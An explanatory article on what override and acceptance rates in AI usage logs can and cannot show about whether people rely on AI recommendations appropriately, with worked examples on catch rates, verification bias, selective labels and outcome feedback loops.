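# Reading voluntary usage patterns as evidence about whether users rely on AI appropriately

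## What reliance on AI means and what usage logs record

People can often turn down an AI system's output. A doctor can dismiss a drug warning, a programmer can reject a suggested line of code, and a driver can take the wheel back from a car that is steering itself. Software records many of these choices in usage logs. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have asked for decades whether people rely on automation appropriately, which roughly means following it where it is reliable and setting it aside where it is not. Usage logs seem like an obvious source of evidence on this question.

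Suppose a hospital department has had an AI tool for a year, and its dashboard shows an override rate of 5%, meaning that staff rejected 5% of the recommendations they saw. (A "recommendation" here is any output that a person may follow or not, such as an alert, a code suggestion, a steering action or a request for approval.) This rate alone doesn't show whether staff rely on the tool well. If five in every hundred recommendations are wrong, staff may have rejected exactly those five, or they may have approved all five and rejected five sound ones. To judge whether 5% is good, a manager would need to define reliance and appropriate reliance, then check how much of each the software recorded.

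### Reliance is an action, trust is an attitude

Reliance means following or using the AI. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses a phrase from earlier work to describe overreliance as "the actual action conducted", as opposed to a feeling or an attitude. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable.

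According to Lee and See, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the machine, and that intention leads to use if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or engaging it may take more effort than it saves. People may also have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions.

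Dashboard readers can easily miss this distinction. GitHub, whose Copilot assistant suggests code as programmers type, tells its customers that a rising acceptance rate "suggests increasing trust and usefulness". It may, but the rate could also rise because a deadline is near and programmers have stopped reading what they accept. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) cites many studies in which time pressure made people depend more on their tools, which can happen without any increase in trust.

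### Four outcomes

Each recommendation is right or wrong, and the person follows it or overrides it. That gives four cells.

| | Person follows the AI | Person overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate override |

The manager's 5% is the right-hand column added together. The dashboard has no information about the rows.

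Many experiments grade people with this table, but its grades can depend on luck, which matters to anyone using it to judge staff. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) give the example of two loan applications with identical records and the same AI prediction. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so the table marks the loan officer right for following the AI in one case and wrong in the other, although nobody could have told the two applications apart. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance. Their alternative, strategy-graded reliance, is based on whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, a person who is unsure should defer, and has done nothing wrong if the AI turns out to be mistaken.

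Appropriate reliance is better defined by the person's strategy than by the outcome. It means following the AI when that is the better choice given what the person could know, and not following it otherwise. Overreliance is following the AI when one should not, and underreliance is not following it when one should. A table that sorts cases by outcome can mislead even when it covers many cases. If no one could have spotted the AI's errors, staff who follow all of them will be counted as overrelying even though they behaved sensibly. The cases in the overreliance cell are therefore only candidates for overreliance, and someone still has to check which of the errors a competent person could have caught.

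The better definition is harder to apply, though, because it compares the AI with the person and so requires an estimate of how well the person would have done alone. It also doesn't measure whether the final decision was good, since a justified override can still lead to a wrong answer. Fok and Weld describe two people, Avery and Blake, who classify images with an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations let both of them see exactly when it is right. Both follow it in those cases and override it in all the others, so their reliance is nearly perfect according to the table. Avery's accuracy rises from 80% alone to 82% with the AI, and Blake's rises from 50% to 55%.

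### Misuse, disuse and the matching of trust to capability

The vocabulary for reliance on AI comes from older work on cockpits and control rooms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined the use of automation as its "voluntary activation or disengagement" by human operators. They used "misuse" for overreliance, which leads people to monitor the machine badly or make decisions biased towards it, and "disuse" for neglect of automation that would have helped.

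"Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse" (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) attributes much disuse to false alarms, which it traces to designers who set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. If a condition occurs once in a thousand cases, an alarm that always detects it but also goes off in 1% of the other cases will produce about ten false alarms for every real one. Operators who learn to ignore that alarm are right that most of its warnings are false.

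Parasuraman and Riley also wrote about "abuse", in which designers and managers impose automation without due regard for its effect on human performance. Abuse can produce both misuse and disuse, so a bad pattern in the logs may be the fault of designers or managers who don't appear in them.

Seven years later, Lee and See asked what would make reliance appropriate, starting with accidents. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not intervene as it flew an Airbus A320 into a crash. After the automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. By contrast, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. A usage log from the *Royal Majesty* would have shown a full day of steady use with no override, which would look like success on many dashboards.

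Lee and See argued that trust should match what the automation can do, and they distinguished three aspects of that match. Calibration is the overall correspondence between trust and capability. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust and leads to misuse, while trust that falls short leads to disuse. Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates more capable automation from less capable. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the system as a whole. A person can be well calibrated on average and still get most cases wrong, for instance by giving the same middling trust to a tool that is excellent at one job and poor at another. Resolution and specificity are especially relevant to reading logs because they imply that behaviour should change when reliability changes, and a single rate for the whole year cannot show such a change.

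### What the log counts as a choice

Logs record decisions at two levels. First, people decide whether to turn the AI on. The opt-in rate is the share of people who switched it on, or the share of occasions when it was available on which someone did. Once the AI is running, people decide what to do with each recommendation. The acceptance rate is the share of recommendations shown that users accepted, and the override rate is the share they rejected, dismissed or reversed. GitHub's Copilot dashboard covers both levels, with one count of daily active users and separate counts of code suggestions shown and accepted.

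Use of a tool and acceptance of its suggestions can move in opposite directions. If every programmer who finds Copilot useless switches it off, those who remain will probably accept a larger share of its suggestions, so the acceptance rate will rise because dissatisfied users have left. A programmer may also switch Copilot on only for the routine work it does well, and then accept nearly every suggestion. That is a sensible way to rely on it, but someone who looks only at the acceptance rate will miss the judgement that went into deciding when to use it.

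"Override" also refers to different acts in different products. A doctor overrides a drug warning by going ahead with the order she had already written. A programmer overrides a suggestion by typing something else, which may take no more thought than continuing to type. A driver overrides the car by steering or braking, perhaps because it made a mistake or perhaps because the exit is coming up. A five per cent override rate in one of these products is therefore not comparable with five per cent in another. When a warning system fails to warn, there is nothing to override, so the override rate doesn't include cases where a doctor relied on the absence of a warning.

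Even within one product, a yes-or-no measure of reliance is often too coarse. Lee and See acknowledged that they treated reliance as engaging or disengaging to simplify the discussion, and that it is "often a more graded process". This simplification works less well for chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a user may adopt one part of an answer and reject another, or accept the chatbot's argument for an option but not choose it. It is unclear which column of the table such a user belongs in.

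### How voluntary the use is

Usage is evidence about someone's judgement only if they could have done otherwise. The chapter *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) covers only choices between relying on the automation and doing the job by manual or less advanced means. It identifies operators' failure to recognise that both options exist as one cause of misuse and disuse. If the setting that controls an AI feature is three menus deep, use is voluntary only in a formal sense, because users may not know they have a choice.

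Use can be more or less voluntary. A default leaves the AI on for everyone who never changes the setting, which raises usage whatever people think of the tool. A mandate removes the choice of whether to use the tool, but people may still choose whether to follow it. A hospital department, for example, may run its tool on every order while staff stay free to reject its recommendations. With a forced acknowledgement, the clinician must click to close an alert before the order can go through, so the logged click may not reflect the clinician's view of the alert.

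Usage targets are a common, milder form of pressure. GitHub, which sells Copilot, describes successful adoption in its rollout advice as most licensed developers activating the tool and using it regularly. In its metrics guide, it considers adoption healthy when more than 60% of licence holders are active in a given week. A programmer whose manager tracks that figure has a reason to keep the tool open that is unrelated to how often it is right.

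### Why evaluators like logs, and what is missing from them

Usage logs take little effort to collect because the software writes them anyway, and they cover everyone who uses the product for as long as they use it. Their main advantage is that they come from real work, while most laboratory evidence on reliance does not. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay participants, many of them crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. A log from a deployed clinical tool records practising clinicians using a real system.

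Usage logs usually don't record whether the AI was right. The software records what it recommended and what the person clicked, but whether the patient had the condition is established later, in another record, if at all. Without that information, the rows of the four-outcome table can't be filled in. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) note in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* that researchers have not agreed on a correct acceptance rate. They report that researchers have called acceptance excessive by three different criteria: when it is higher than the AI's accuracy; when it is higher for wrong recommendations than for right ones; or when it is higher for wrong recommendations where the person alone would have been right than for right recommendations where the person alone would have been wrong. All three criteria require information about the AI's correctness, and the third also requires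 knowing what the person would have done unaided.

Usage logs also rarely record what the person would have answered without the AI. A clinician who accepts a recommendation may have reached the same conclusion before reading it. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the acceptance then reflects agreement, not necessarily reliance. In 20 of the 22 experiments in the review, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, but hardly any workplace would ask its staff to do every task twice. Formal definitions of reliance also use the person's own answer. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) count reliance only where that answer differs from the AI's.

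Padmakumar and colleagues used keystrokes and screenshots to list the steps a person took with AI help, then estimated by simulation the steps an average person would have needed without it. Their offloading score is the fraction of steps saved, so a job that took six steps and would have taken ten scores 0.4. They gave 20 freelance developers one hour for a programming task and another 20 four hours. The score was higher under the short limit, 0.451 against 0.308, and the difference was statistically significant. The share of AI-written code that developers kept, a more ordinary usage measure, was 15% against 5%, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.072). The paper takes this as a failure of the usage measure. That seems too strong, because a threefold difference that narrowly misses the threshold in a sample of 40 may only mean that the sample was small. The method does show that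 detailed logs can support a guess about unaided work. The guess is for an average person, and it covers the amount of work but not its correctness.

Usage logs also tend to omit whether the person checked the AI's output. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* that final results cannot separate active, reasoned reliance from blind compliance, so they looked for the difference in more detailed records. They had 77 people solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip using a chatbot whose answers contained planted, plausible falsehoods, while a browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. Participants who accepted few of the falsehoods tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit text after pasting it, while those who accepted many skipped that first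 reading and copied whole sections at once. These are correlations in a small sample from two universities. The researchers also told participants to use the chatbot, so the results don't show how people decide whether to use one. They do suggest that logs recording more than acceptance and rejection can contain some evidence of attention, but that evidence is unreliable. Some participants who relied too much on the chatbot hesitated over a false answer and asked follow-up questions about it before accepting it.

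## What an override or acceptance rate can show by itself

Staff in the hospital department rejected 5% of an AI tool's recommendations. Suppose their manager learns from an audit how often the tool is wrong overall. She still can't tell from the 5% whether staff rejected the bad recommendations or the good ones. Simple arithmetic shows why, and also shows the few things she can conclude.

### One equation with two unknowns

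When people override a recommendation, it is either wrong or right. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that people override, and the false override rate is the share of right ones that they override. The error rate is the share of all the AI's recommendations that are wrong. Together these give the override rate:

override rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false override rate

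If people must either follow or override each recommendation, the acceptance rate is one minus the override rate, so the same problem affects both.

If the error rate and the override rate are both 5%, the user could be catching every error and overriding no correct answers, or could be overriding 5% of answers at random, which on average would catch only 5% of the errors and override 5% of the correct answers. The manager can't solve for the catch rate or the false override rate because she has only one equation for the two.

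Someone who knows both the override rate and the AI's error rate can still set limits on the share of all cases in which the AI was wrong and someone overrode it. The maximum is the smaller of the two rates. The minimum is their sum minus 100%, or zero if that is negative. For most tools the two rates add up to far less than 100%, so the minimum is zero.

The minimum becomes useful when a system is usually wrong and people usually override it. If 90 of a system's 100 alerts are wrong and people override 95 of the 100, then at least 85 alerts are both wrong and overridden, so people override at least 94% of the wrong alerts. They also override at least half of the right ones, because at most 90 of the 95 overrides can be of wrong alerts, and the other 5 must be among the 10 right alerts.

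### Two readers with the same override rate

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, each case has two possible answers, such as "biopsy" and "no biopsy", and the AI is wrong in 100 of them. Two readers each override 100 recommendations. Because there are only two options, overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations the reader overrode (of 100) | 90 | 10 |
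| Right recommendations the reader overrode (of 900) | 10 | 90 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 10% |
| False override rate | 1.1% | 10% |
| Final answers correct | 98% | 82% |

The AI alone scores 90%, so Reader A improves on it by eight points and Reader B does eight points worse, yet their dashboards are identical. Overriding 10% of cases at random would produce about the same results as Reader B's, since it would reverse about 10 of the 100 errors and 90 of the 900 right answers.

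Both readers follow the AI in 90% of cases, and the AI is right in 90% of cases. A person could produce that match without looking at a single case, so it doesn't show good calibration.

A change in the override rate doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell, either. Suppose each reader's override rate falls from 10% to 8%. Reader A's accuracy drops from 98% to 96% if they catch 70 errors instead of 90, while Reader B's rises from 82% to 84% if they reject 70 right answers instead of 90. When errors are rare, small changes in the false override rate also have a large effect on the overall override rate. At a 10% error rate, a one-point rise in the false override rate raises the overall rate as much as a nine-point rise in the catch rate.

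*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) gives the range of accuracy that a given following rate allows. If an AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time, final accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. The range is widest when the following rate equals the AI's accuracy, so a match between the two looks reassuring but is among the least informative results a dashboard can show. The paper's second example, with a following rate of 90%, incorrectly gives a range of 43.3% to 77.7%. Overriding 10% of cases can move accuracy up or down by at most ten points, so the range should be 56.7% to 76.7%.

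*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows that in any two-option task, people who override an AI more than twice as often as it is wrong always end up less accurate than the AI alone. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, for example, anyone who overrides more than 20% of its recommendations must be rejecting more right answers than wrong ones.

They also suggest calling a following rate below the AI's accuracy underreliance and one above it overreliance. Neither term would apply to Reader B, which seems a good reason not to use them for judging staff. Their equations are more helpful if the manager also knows how many final answers were correct. In a two-option task, the share of cases that are correct overrides is half of (final accuracy + AI error rate + override rate − 1). For Reader A, that is half of (0.98 + 0.10 + 0.10 − 1), or 9% of cases, which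 matches the table.

One experiment shows how easily the rates can mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. They overrode 30.5% of the advice. Of those 30.5 percentage points, 20.8 were overrides of right advice and 9.7 were overrides of wrong advice, so an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to fix one.

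Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, with explanations. This second group followed the AI in 74% of cases, almost exactly the share it got right, but caught only 35.4% of its errors, compared with 43.8% in the first group. The second group's final accuracy was still higher, at 66.9% against 61.8%, because following a mostly correct AI more often usually makes people right more often, and both groups would have been more accurate if they had accepted every overall verdict.

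### Comparing the AI with the person's own judgement

The table for Readers A and B leaves out what each reader would have answered alone. Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI when its answer differs from the one the person would have given alone.

They then calculate how well a rational decision-maker could do with the same two advisers. If she had to use the same adviser for every case, she would pick the better one, and her score would be the rational baseline. If she knew how likely each adviser was to be right in each case, she could choose between them case by case, and her higher score would be the rational benchmark. The appropriate reliance level is how often she would then side with the AI when the advisers disagree.

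A person can fall short of the benchmark by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it in the wrong cases. To separate these causes, Guo and colleagues calculate the best score the rational decision-maker could get if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. The reliance loss is the benchmark minus this score, and the discrimination loss is this score minus the person's actual score. They divide both losses by the difference between the baseline and the benchmark, so each is a fraction of what the person could have added.

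Suppose two new readers, C and D, have the same unaided judgement. Out of 1,000 two-option cases, each agrees with the AI on 800, and the shared answer is right in 760 of those. In the other 200, the AI is right 140 times and the reader 60 times. The AI alone scores 90%, and either reader alone scores 82%. If the cases contain enough information to settle every disagreement, the benchmark is 96% and the appropriate reliance level is 70%.

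Reader C follows the AI in exactly 70% of disagreements, but the AI is wrong in 30 of those 140 cases. C's final accuracy is 90%, no better than the AI alone. C has no reliance loss, but the discrimination loss equals all six points that were available. Reader D follows the AI in only half of the disagreements, but the AI is right each time D follows it, and D's final accuracy is 92%. D has no discrimination loss but loses four of the six points by following the AI too rarely.

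In a log, C's override rate would be 6% and D's 10%. The appropriate rate here is 6%, even though D's rate matches the AI's error rate, because in 40 cases the reader would have made the same mistake as the AI and had no reason to override it.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and others in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Participants followed the AI more often than the benchmark, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the reduction came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. If that holds elsewhere, telling staff to override more or less often will achieve little unless they also get better at choosing when to do so.

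The benchmark is hard to estimate. If no two cases are alike, treating the recorded outcomes as knowable gives the rational decision-maker perfect foresight, which makes people seem worse at discriminating between cases than they are. Guo and colleagues treat that version of the benchmark as an upper limit. They also calculated a more cautious version that groups similar cases, and report that their conclusions held.

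### Laboratory measures that use a first answer

Ordinary logs don't record the user's unaided answer, which this analysis requires. Researchers get it in the laboratory by asking people to decide before they see the advice and again afterwards.

The simplest measure is the switch rate, which *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) defines as the share of disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer, regardless of who was right. Two other common measures do account for who was right, and Raees and Papangelis found each of them in about ten of the 22 experiments they reviewed. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched when they were wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person didn't switch when they were right and the AI was wrong.

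| | Reader C | Reader D |
|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | 70% | 50% |
| Relative AI reliance | 79% | 71% |
| Relative self-reliance | 50% | 100% |
| Final accuracy | 90% | 92% |

Signal detection theory offers another way to combine these figures. It measures how well people distinguish right advice from wrong separately from their general tendency to accept or reject advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied it to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, including skin-cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. People disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. In those cases, they adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. These pooled figures give a discrimination score of about 0.4, where zero means no ability to tell good advice from bad, and show a clear tendency to reject advice. The 80% rejection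 rate for wrong advice is therefore weak evidence of good judgement, because people also rejected 66% of the right advice they disagreed with.

Srinivasan and Thomason asked participants to rate their trust in a simulated AI after every case. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. A doctor's overall acceptance or override rate would average over these differences.

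Researchers disagree about how to treat cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. The relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance measures exclude them. *Calibrating Reliance*, by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, includes some of them in its study of more than 300 medical professionals. If the doctor and the AI were both right throughout, the case counts as appropriate reliance only if the doctor became more confident after seeing the advice. The reported rate of appropriate reliance, 28%, is hard to interpret because a doctor who was right and already fully confident can't become more confident, so the case counts as a failure. The study also found that doctors switched to the AI's answer in 28% of disagreements, which is easier to interpret.

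Asking people for a first answer may also change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people can anchor on their initial guess. Some of the stubbornness in Berger's data may therefore come from people having just committed to an answer. Clinicians who see the AI's recommendation first might defer to it more.

### When never overriding is appropriate

A zero override rate looks like negligence, but checking takes time, and sometimes that time is worth more than the errors it would prevent. Checking a recommendation pays only if

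error rate × chance of detecting an error × loss from a missed error > cost of checking

Suppose a check takes one minute and finds 80% of errors, and a missed error takes 60 minutes to fix. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a check saves 0.48 minutes on average, less than the minute it takes. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, a check saves 2.4 minutes and is worth doing. Checking breaks even at an error rate of about 2.1%. Below that rate, a sensible person accepts everything without checking and has an override rate of zero, even though some of what they accept is wrong.

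The value of checking depends as much on the person's chance of catching a mistake as on how often the AI makes one. Someone who has no way to spot a mistake gains nothing by checking, however serious the mistake would be. They need a better way to check, or someone else to do it.

People can also choose how long to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error rises with time but with diminishing returns. In his main example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it is as bad as losing 600. Checking is worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above about 0.85%. Above that level, a worker who checks for the best length of time misses errors in about 0.85% of cases whatever the AI's error rate, because the best checking time is longer for a worse AI.

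In Lijo's example, the ideal worker catches about 92% of errors when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 83% when it is wrong 5% of the time, 58% when it is wrong 2% of the time, and none when it is wrong less than 0.85% of the time. A manager who saw the catch rate fall as the tool improved might mistake the staff's sensible adjustment for complacency.

People can also stop checking because they overestimate the tool. In the same model, someone who thinks the AI makes a tenth of the errors it does appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but the overall result is a loss of 33.5 minutes once others have dealt with the missed errors. Lijo found a similar pattern in an experiment that used AI models, not people, as reviewers. Reviewers whose instructions understated the error rate checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead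 of none.

Someone has to know the error rate to justify not checking. In Lijo's example, they would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%. A zero override rate isn't evidence that anyone did such an audit.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) shows that a fully informed, rational person may follow an AI that is less accurate than they are. Suppose a right answer gains someone the equivalent of ten minutes, a wrong one loses them ten, and working out the answer takes two. A person who would be right 85% of the time alone should still accept the AI's answer if it is right at least 75% of the time. Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance and attribute it to incentives. That seems fair when one person saves the effort and another suffers from the mistake, as with a hurried clinician and a patient. If the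 same person saves the effort and suffers from the mistake, accepting the answer may be a good decision.

In one experiment, 180 people classified distorted images with AI advice. One group earned a bonus for classifying images correctly on their own when the AI's confidence was low, but their maximum pay was the same as everyone else's. Overreliance fell significantly in that group, so an override rate partly measures what people gain by overriding.

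### What a bare rate can establish

An override rate limits how many errors people can have caught, even when the tool's error rate is unknown. If staff overrode 5% of 1,000 recommendations, they caught at most 50 errors. This limit can be used to check a claim that human review makes a tool safe. If an audit finds that the tool is wrong 20% of the time, staff caught at most a quarter of its errors and missed at least 150. A manager can reject the claim on that basis without knowing anything about individual cases.

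An override rate of zero means that nobody who saw the recommendations corrected any of them, and a rate of 100% means that nobody followed any. Both are stronger evidence when there are many cases. Suppose a careful reader catches 80% of errors, never rejects a right answer, and works with an AI that is wrong 5% of the time. That reader would have a 44% chance of overriding nothing in 20 recommendations, but only about a one in 3,500 chance in 200. Zero overrides in 200 recommendations would therefore be good evidence that the reader isn't catching anywhere near 80% of errors. The manager would then need to ask whether a competent person could have spotted those errors, and whether looking for them was worth the time.

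## Checking whether the AI was right in the logged cases

To calculate a catch rate, the manager whose staff overrode 5% of recommendations needs to know which recommendations were wrong. She can check a sample of cases against reference judgements, which are independent verdicts on whether each recommendation was right. These may come from an expert's review, a later outcome, an automated test or another AI model.

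### Deciding what counts as right

Some questions have one answer, such as whether a medical note kept the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns, but competent clinicians can disagree on others, such as whether the note is complete enough. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends that reviewers settle on a single answer for questions of fact, but record the disagreement where both views are defensible. For questions of judgement, a recommendation can count as right if it falls within the range of expert views.

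Reviewers should also judge the AI's recommendation separately from what the user did next, since a clinician may reject a wrong dose and then order a different wrong one. Some cases will have no clear answer. Reviewers should put these in their own category and publish the count, because dropping them would probably remove the hardest cases.

### Why accepted recommendations need checking too

It is tempting to review only the overrides, because there are few of them and each one marks a disagreement. Suppose a log holds 10,000 recommendations, of which staff overrode 500. Reviewers check a random 200 of the overrides and find that the AI was wrong in 160, or 80%. They also check a random 400 of the 9,500 acceptances and find that the AI was wrong in 12, or 3%. Applying each percentage to its whole group gives these estimates:

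| | Staff overrode | Staff accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI was wrong** | 400 | 285 | 685 |
| **AI was right** | 100 | 9,215 | 9,315 |
| **Total** | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Staff caught 400 of the AI's 685 errors, a catch rate of 58%. They overrode 100 of its 9,315 correct recommendations, a false override rate of about 1%.

If the reviewers had looked only at overrides, they would have learned that 80% were justified but would not have found the 285 errors that staff missed. The 80% would have been the same whether staff had caught every error or only 22% of them, as they would have if 15% of the acceptances had been wrong.

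Medical researchers call this mistake verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if only patients with a positive scan get the definitive test, few of the scan's misses are found, so the scan seems more sensitive than it is. In a usage log, an override corresponds to the positive scan.

Weighting matters as much as sampling because each acceptance in the sample represents about 24 in the log, while each override represents 2.5. Someone who pooled the 600 reviewed cases without weighting them would count 172 errors, find that staff had overridden 160 of them, and report a catch rate of 93%.

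The 58% catch rate is also imprecise, because one more error in the acceptance sample would add about 24 missed errors to the estimate. With 12 errors in 400 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of acceptances that were wrong runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%. The number of missed errors could therefore be between about 164 and 491, and the catch rate between 45% and 71%. Sampling error in the overrides alone would move the catch rate only between about 56% and 60%. Extra reviewing time is therefore better spent on acceptances, though the manager would need to review about four times as many to halve the width of the interval. Statistical adjustment is a poor substitute for those reviews. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, found that the usual corrections don't work well when there are few missed cases to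 learn from.

### Blind review and agreement between reviewers

Reviewers who see the AI's answer may be biased towards it. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. Reviewers should therefore reach their own answer before they see the AI's, and they shouldn't know whether the user accepted it. Later entries in a patient's record usually reveal what the clinician did, so someone has to cut each record off at the moment of the recommendation. They also have to mix the overrides in with the acceptances.

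At least two reviewers should judge the same cases independently. Their raw agreement means little when errors are rare, because two people who each mark a random 3% of cases as wrong will still agree on about 94% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

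Reviewers can also agree with each other and be wrong, so it helps to include some cases whose outcome is already known. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review code changes without telling them who or what had written each one. The changes included 47 by human programmers that the projects had already adopted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these.

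Even a much lower rate of reviewer error would change the manager's result. If her reviewers mark 1% of correct recommendations as wrong, about 4 of the 12 errors they found in acceptances were actually correct recommendations. The estimate of missed errors then falls to about 190, and the catch rate rises to 68%. A second reviewer should recheck those 12 cases and a random sample of the acceptances judged correct, because rechecking only the 12 could lower the error count but not raise it.

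### Choosing a source for the verdict

| Source | Cost | Delay | Main biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | High, since each case takes skilled time | Days or weeks | Deference to the AI, hindsight, differences between reviewers |
| Later outcome | Low if the records exist | Days to years | Missing for actions nobody took, changed by the user's response, affected by luck |
| Automated test | Low once someone has written the test | Seconds or minutes | Ignores whatever the test leaves out, may reject valid alternatives |
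| Model grader | Low | Seconds | Overlooks omissions, may favour AI-written text or share the AI's errors |

A model grader is an AI model that scores another system's output. *Artificial Authority*, a review of such graders in healthcare, describes one that assessed a clinical summary in 22 seconds, compared with about ten minutes for physicians. At ten minutes each, the manager's 600 reviews would take 100 hours, or 200 if two people reviewed every case.

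Automated tests are mostly available for software, and passing them is a lower standard than satisfying an expert. METR's maintainers reviewed 296 code changes written by AI models from mid-2024 to late 2025. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been good enough to adopt, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. Some broke other code or failed to fix the problem, and others were badly written. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write them to confirm one specific change, so a different but valid solution may fail. In a small check, METR found that the tests had rejected a valid solution for only one of 27 problems.

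### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

A later outcome can show whether the AI was right, but only for the action that somebody took. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls working with a company that made small loans. When the AI predicted a default and a loan officer had granted the loan anyway, the repayment records showed which of them was right. When the AI favoured a loan that the officer had refused, there was no repayment record to check. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this the selective labels problem. Their example was bail, where a court can find out whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases them.

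Suppose an AI recommends granting 1,000 loans. Officers grant 900 of them, of which 45 default, and refuse the other 100. The officers missed 45 errors and may have caught anywhere from 0 to 100, so their catch rate is between 0% and 69%. If the refused applicants would have defaulted at the same 5% rate as the others, the catch rate would be 10%, but officers may have refused them because of something they noticed in an interview and never wrote down. In that situation, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible values. A single estimate requires assuming that the recorded information accounts for the officers' choices and that every kind of applicant had some chance of a loan.

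Differences between decision-makers can fill some of the gap. Lenient judges release defendants whom strict judges would detain, and Lakkaraju and colleagues use that variation to compare algorithms with people. Another approach is to randomise whether the decision-maker sees the AI's advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that this reveals how much the advice changes the rate of wrong decisions, but not the rate itself.

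In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, an algorithm recommended either cash bail or release without payment, and the judge saw the recommendation in only some cases. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases without the advice and 24.5% of cases with it. Seeing the advice did not significantly change the rate of wrong decisions. In a log of the cases with advice, the acceptance rate would be about 75%, but the judge would have agreed with the algorithm in about 70% of cases anyway. Only some of the judge's overrides could be checked against what happened next. In 17.1% of the cases with advice, the judge released someone for whom the algorithm had recommended cash bail, and the records showed how that person then behaved. In another 7.4%, the judge imposed cash bail against a recommendation of release, so nobody could know how that person would have behaved if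 released without payment.

Outcome data can't cover applicants who never got a loan, but experts can review their files. The experts still won't know what the loan officer noticed in the interview.

### Outcomes that the user's response changed

A fully visible outcome can also mislead. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that warns that a patient with sepsis may develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians who act on the warning give fluids and a steroid, and if the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure never falls. Anyone comparing warnings with outcomes would then count a correct warning as a false alarm.

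Judging warnings by outcomes can reverse the assessment of reliance, because acting on a correct warning can prevent the event it predicted. Suppose the system correctly warns about 100 patients, and staff act on 80 warnings and prevent the predicted drop in 60 of those patients. Those 60 warnings would then look wrong, and staff would appear to have over-relied on the system. If staff had treated nobody, all 100 warnings would have proved right, and the outcomes would have shown no overreliance.

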